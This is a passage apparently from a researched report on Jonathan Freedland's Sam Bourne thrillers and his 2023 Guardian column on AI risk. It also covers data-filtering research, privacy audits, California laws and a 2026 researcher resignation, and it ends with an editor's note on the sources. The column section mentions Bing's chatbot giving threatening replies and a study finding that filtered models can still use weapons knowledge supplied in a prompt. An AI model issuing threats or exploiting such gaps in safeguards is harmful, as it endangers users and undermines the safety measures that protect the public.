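In the same 2012 interview, he said he admired *The Day of the Jackal*, Frederick Forsyth's novel about a plot to kill Charles de Gaulle. Readers know that de Gaulle survived, so the suspense comes from watching the assassin prepare. Freedland later used a similar technique for real events in *The Escape Artist*, where the prologue gives away much of Vrba's escape. Franklin thought the real suspense started once the two men were out.

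In *The Righteous Men* (2006), Will Monroe, a young New York Times reporter, covers the murders of a pimp and a militia man, and finds that people who knew them had called both men righteous. Then Hasidic Jews in Brooklyn kidnap his wife. The plot is based on a Jewish legend that the world survives because of 36 righteous people, who may not know they are among the 36. A Christian sect is killing them to bring about the Second Coming. Its members believe that Christians have replaced the Jews as God's chosen people, which is a real and old doctrine.

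The Daily Mirror, for which Freedland had once written, called the novel the biggest challenger to Dan Brown's crown. The crime writer Michael Dibdin wrote a damning review for the Guardian and offered to withdraw it if it was too awkward to print. Alan Rusbridger accepted the offer, and The Times ran the review as "Conspiring against credibility". The review did little harm to sales. Richard and Judy, whose television book club could make a bestseller, chose the novel as a summer read, and it went to number one on the Sunday Times list.

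*To Kill the Truth* (2019) is closer to the news. Holocaust survivors and historians are dying in mysterious circumstances, and someone is burning down the world's great libraries. According to Hachette New Zealand's summary, the governor of Virginia asks Maggie Costello, a former White House operative, to stop the killings while Black Lives Matter protesters clash with people who deny that slavery happened. One of the deniers is suing a historian for calling him a "slavery denier". His lawsuit closely resembles the Irving case, which Freedland had reported on. The far-right conspirators want to destroy the evidence so that they can rewrite the past.

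The Arts Desk's *Sam Bourne* called the novel a "taut thriller of big ideas". The Jewish Chronicle's *Book review* (2019) judged it "far from perfect", though the paper employed Freedland, but more in tune with its time than most thrillers of the Dan Brown type. Crime Review's *To Kill the Truth* found the plot "chillingly plausible" and cited a survey in which five per cent of British adults did not believe the Holocaust had happened. The survey weakens the premise, however, because those people disbelieved in the Holocaust while the archives were intact, so a conspirator would hardly need to burn them. Three years later, Freedland came closer to the problem of people rejecting the evidence they have when he wrote about those who had Vrba's report and dismissed it.

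His other thrillers are:

- *The Last Testament* (2007)
- *The Final Reckoning* (2008), based on the true story of Holocaust survivors who hunted Nazis for revenge
- *The Chosen One* (2010)
- *Pantheon* (2012)
- *The 3rd Woman* (2015), as Jonathan Freedland
- *To Kill the President* (2017)
- *To Kill a Man* (2020)

His publishers give different sales figures for the Sam Bourne novels. Quercus' *Sam Bourne* puts combined sales of the first seven at more than two million copies, in over thirty languages. The biography from John Murray Press appears to attribute two million to *The Righteous Men* alone. The Quercus figure is more likely to be right, because the John Murray figure would leave almost no sales for the other six novels, which were also bestsellers.

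## Artificial intelligence in the columns

Freedland wrote about artificial intelligence in "The future of AI is chilling", a Guardian column of 26 May 2023. The column opens with threatening replies from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, a program that answers typed questions in ordinary language using a model trained on large amounts of text. The alarm that spring was about existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

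Readers wrote in to object that there was no evidence of AI sentience, that the real danger was human misuse, and that the fears were overblown. The objection about sentience weakens the column's opening, because a chatbot composes its replies from patterns in human writing, which includes plenty of menacing robots. A threat from Bing is therefore poor evidence that the program wished to carry it out. But Freedland's practical proposals don't depend on sentience, since a program with no feelings could still explain how to make a weapon.

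### The proposals

Freedland suggested withholding knowledge of biotechnology and nuclear technology from AI systems. On this point he was closer to the readers who worried about misuse than they may have thought, because someone planning an attack is an obvious user of such knowledge.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested a version of the idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of a body of text, then trained models from scratch on what remained. The missing knowledge was hard to restore, even with extensive further training on the subject, and the models did no worse on unrelated tasks. But they could still use the dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt, so filtering offers less protection when a model can search the web.

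He also wanted to keep personal data out, which developers were far from doing. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong and colleagues audited a large public collection of images and captions gathered from the web for training AI. They found identity documents and job applications in a small sample.

Legislators have done more about openness. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Another California law from that year, SB 243, partly meets Freedland's demand that bots identify themselves as bots. It applies to companion chatbots and requires a notice where a reasonable person might otherwise think they were talking to a human.

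### Present abuses and future dangers

Freedland treated AI as a test of democracy. Kenan Malik, an Observer columnist, also wanted people to decide collectively what to do with the technology, but thought talk of extinction made this harder. In *Moral Outsourcing from Humans to Machines*, Malik (2023) was responding to a statement on extinction risk whose signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and did not mention Freedland.

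Malik began with Randal Quran Reid, a young black man whom police in Georgia arrested for thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. The warrants rested on a false facial recognition match, and Reid spent six days in jail. Malik blamed the people who built the software and those who trusted the match and ignored Reid's protests. In his view, fear of the machine excuses these people, and regulation becomes something imposed from above to protect the public.

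Reid's case is a good reason to regulate facial recognition, but it doesn't justify leaving weapons knowledge in a chatbot. Openness from companies could help with both problems. Malik's argument is stronger as a complaint about attention, because a newspaper that leads on extinction has less room to cover a wrongful arrest. His description of ChatGPT as "supremely good at cutting and pasting text" is now outdated.

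Church Times' *Press* (2023) put the case about misuse more sharply, arguing that "AIs thoroughly controlled by malevolent actors are what we need to fear". It also pointed out that The Times had exaggerated a warning from Matt Clifford, an adviser to the prime minister. The Times reported him as warning that AI could be powerful enough to kill many people within two years, but his full answer was that nobody knew and that two years was at the extreme end of the forecasts.

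Malik (2024) returned to the subject the next year through H. G. Wells, who imagined a world government saving humanity from a terrible new technology without consulting the people it governed. Malik saw distrust of ordinary people in Wells's fear, and compared that fear to the awe and dread that surround AI. The comparison is a useful warning about who gets to write the rules, but a weaker objection to a columnist who presents the problem as one for democracy to solve.

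### The argument in 2026

Extinction risk became front-page news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Coxon had spent three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. Huamani (2026) reported his complaint that the companies were not developing AI responsibly. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake.

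Malik suspected in 2023 that such warnings flattered the companies and helped their profits. That suspicion is hard to apply to Coxon, who told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested.

Some people still believed the fears were overblown after his resignation. Newport argued in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build superintelligent AI. People inside Anthropic disagreed. In an earlier post, Newport quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, but it makes the fear harder to dismiss as a layman's reaction to a rude chatbot.

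Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not said what anyone was supposed to do. Freedland's column did offer measures that a government could enact, such as filtering and labelling, though these would leave superintelligent AI legal. UnHerd (2026) reported that the Labour MP Alex Sobel had just introduced a more drastic measure, a bill to prohibit its development.

The 24 October 2025 episode of Freedland's American podcast was about Donald Trump's tactics against protesters. The Guardian's description of the episode mentions an AI-generated video Trump had posted, which showed him as a king dropping excrement on protesters from a fighter jet.

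---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the report. I did not use the text of Freedland's column (S5). The researcher's tool barred opening the Guardian page or looking for the column elsewhere, which ruled out the Guardian Weekly copy because it is the same column. The section's account of the column comes from your brief, so it does not cover the full list of dangers or the people Freedland relies on. The two California laws and the papers by O'Brien and Hong come from my general knowledge, not the supplied pages, and need checking.
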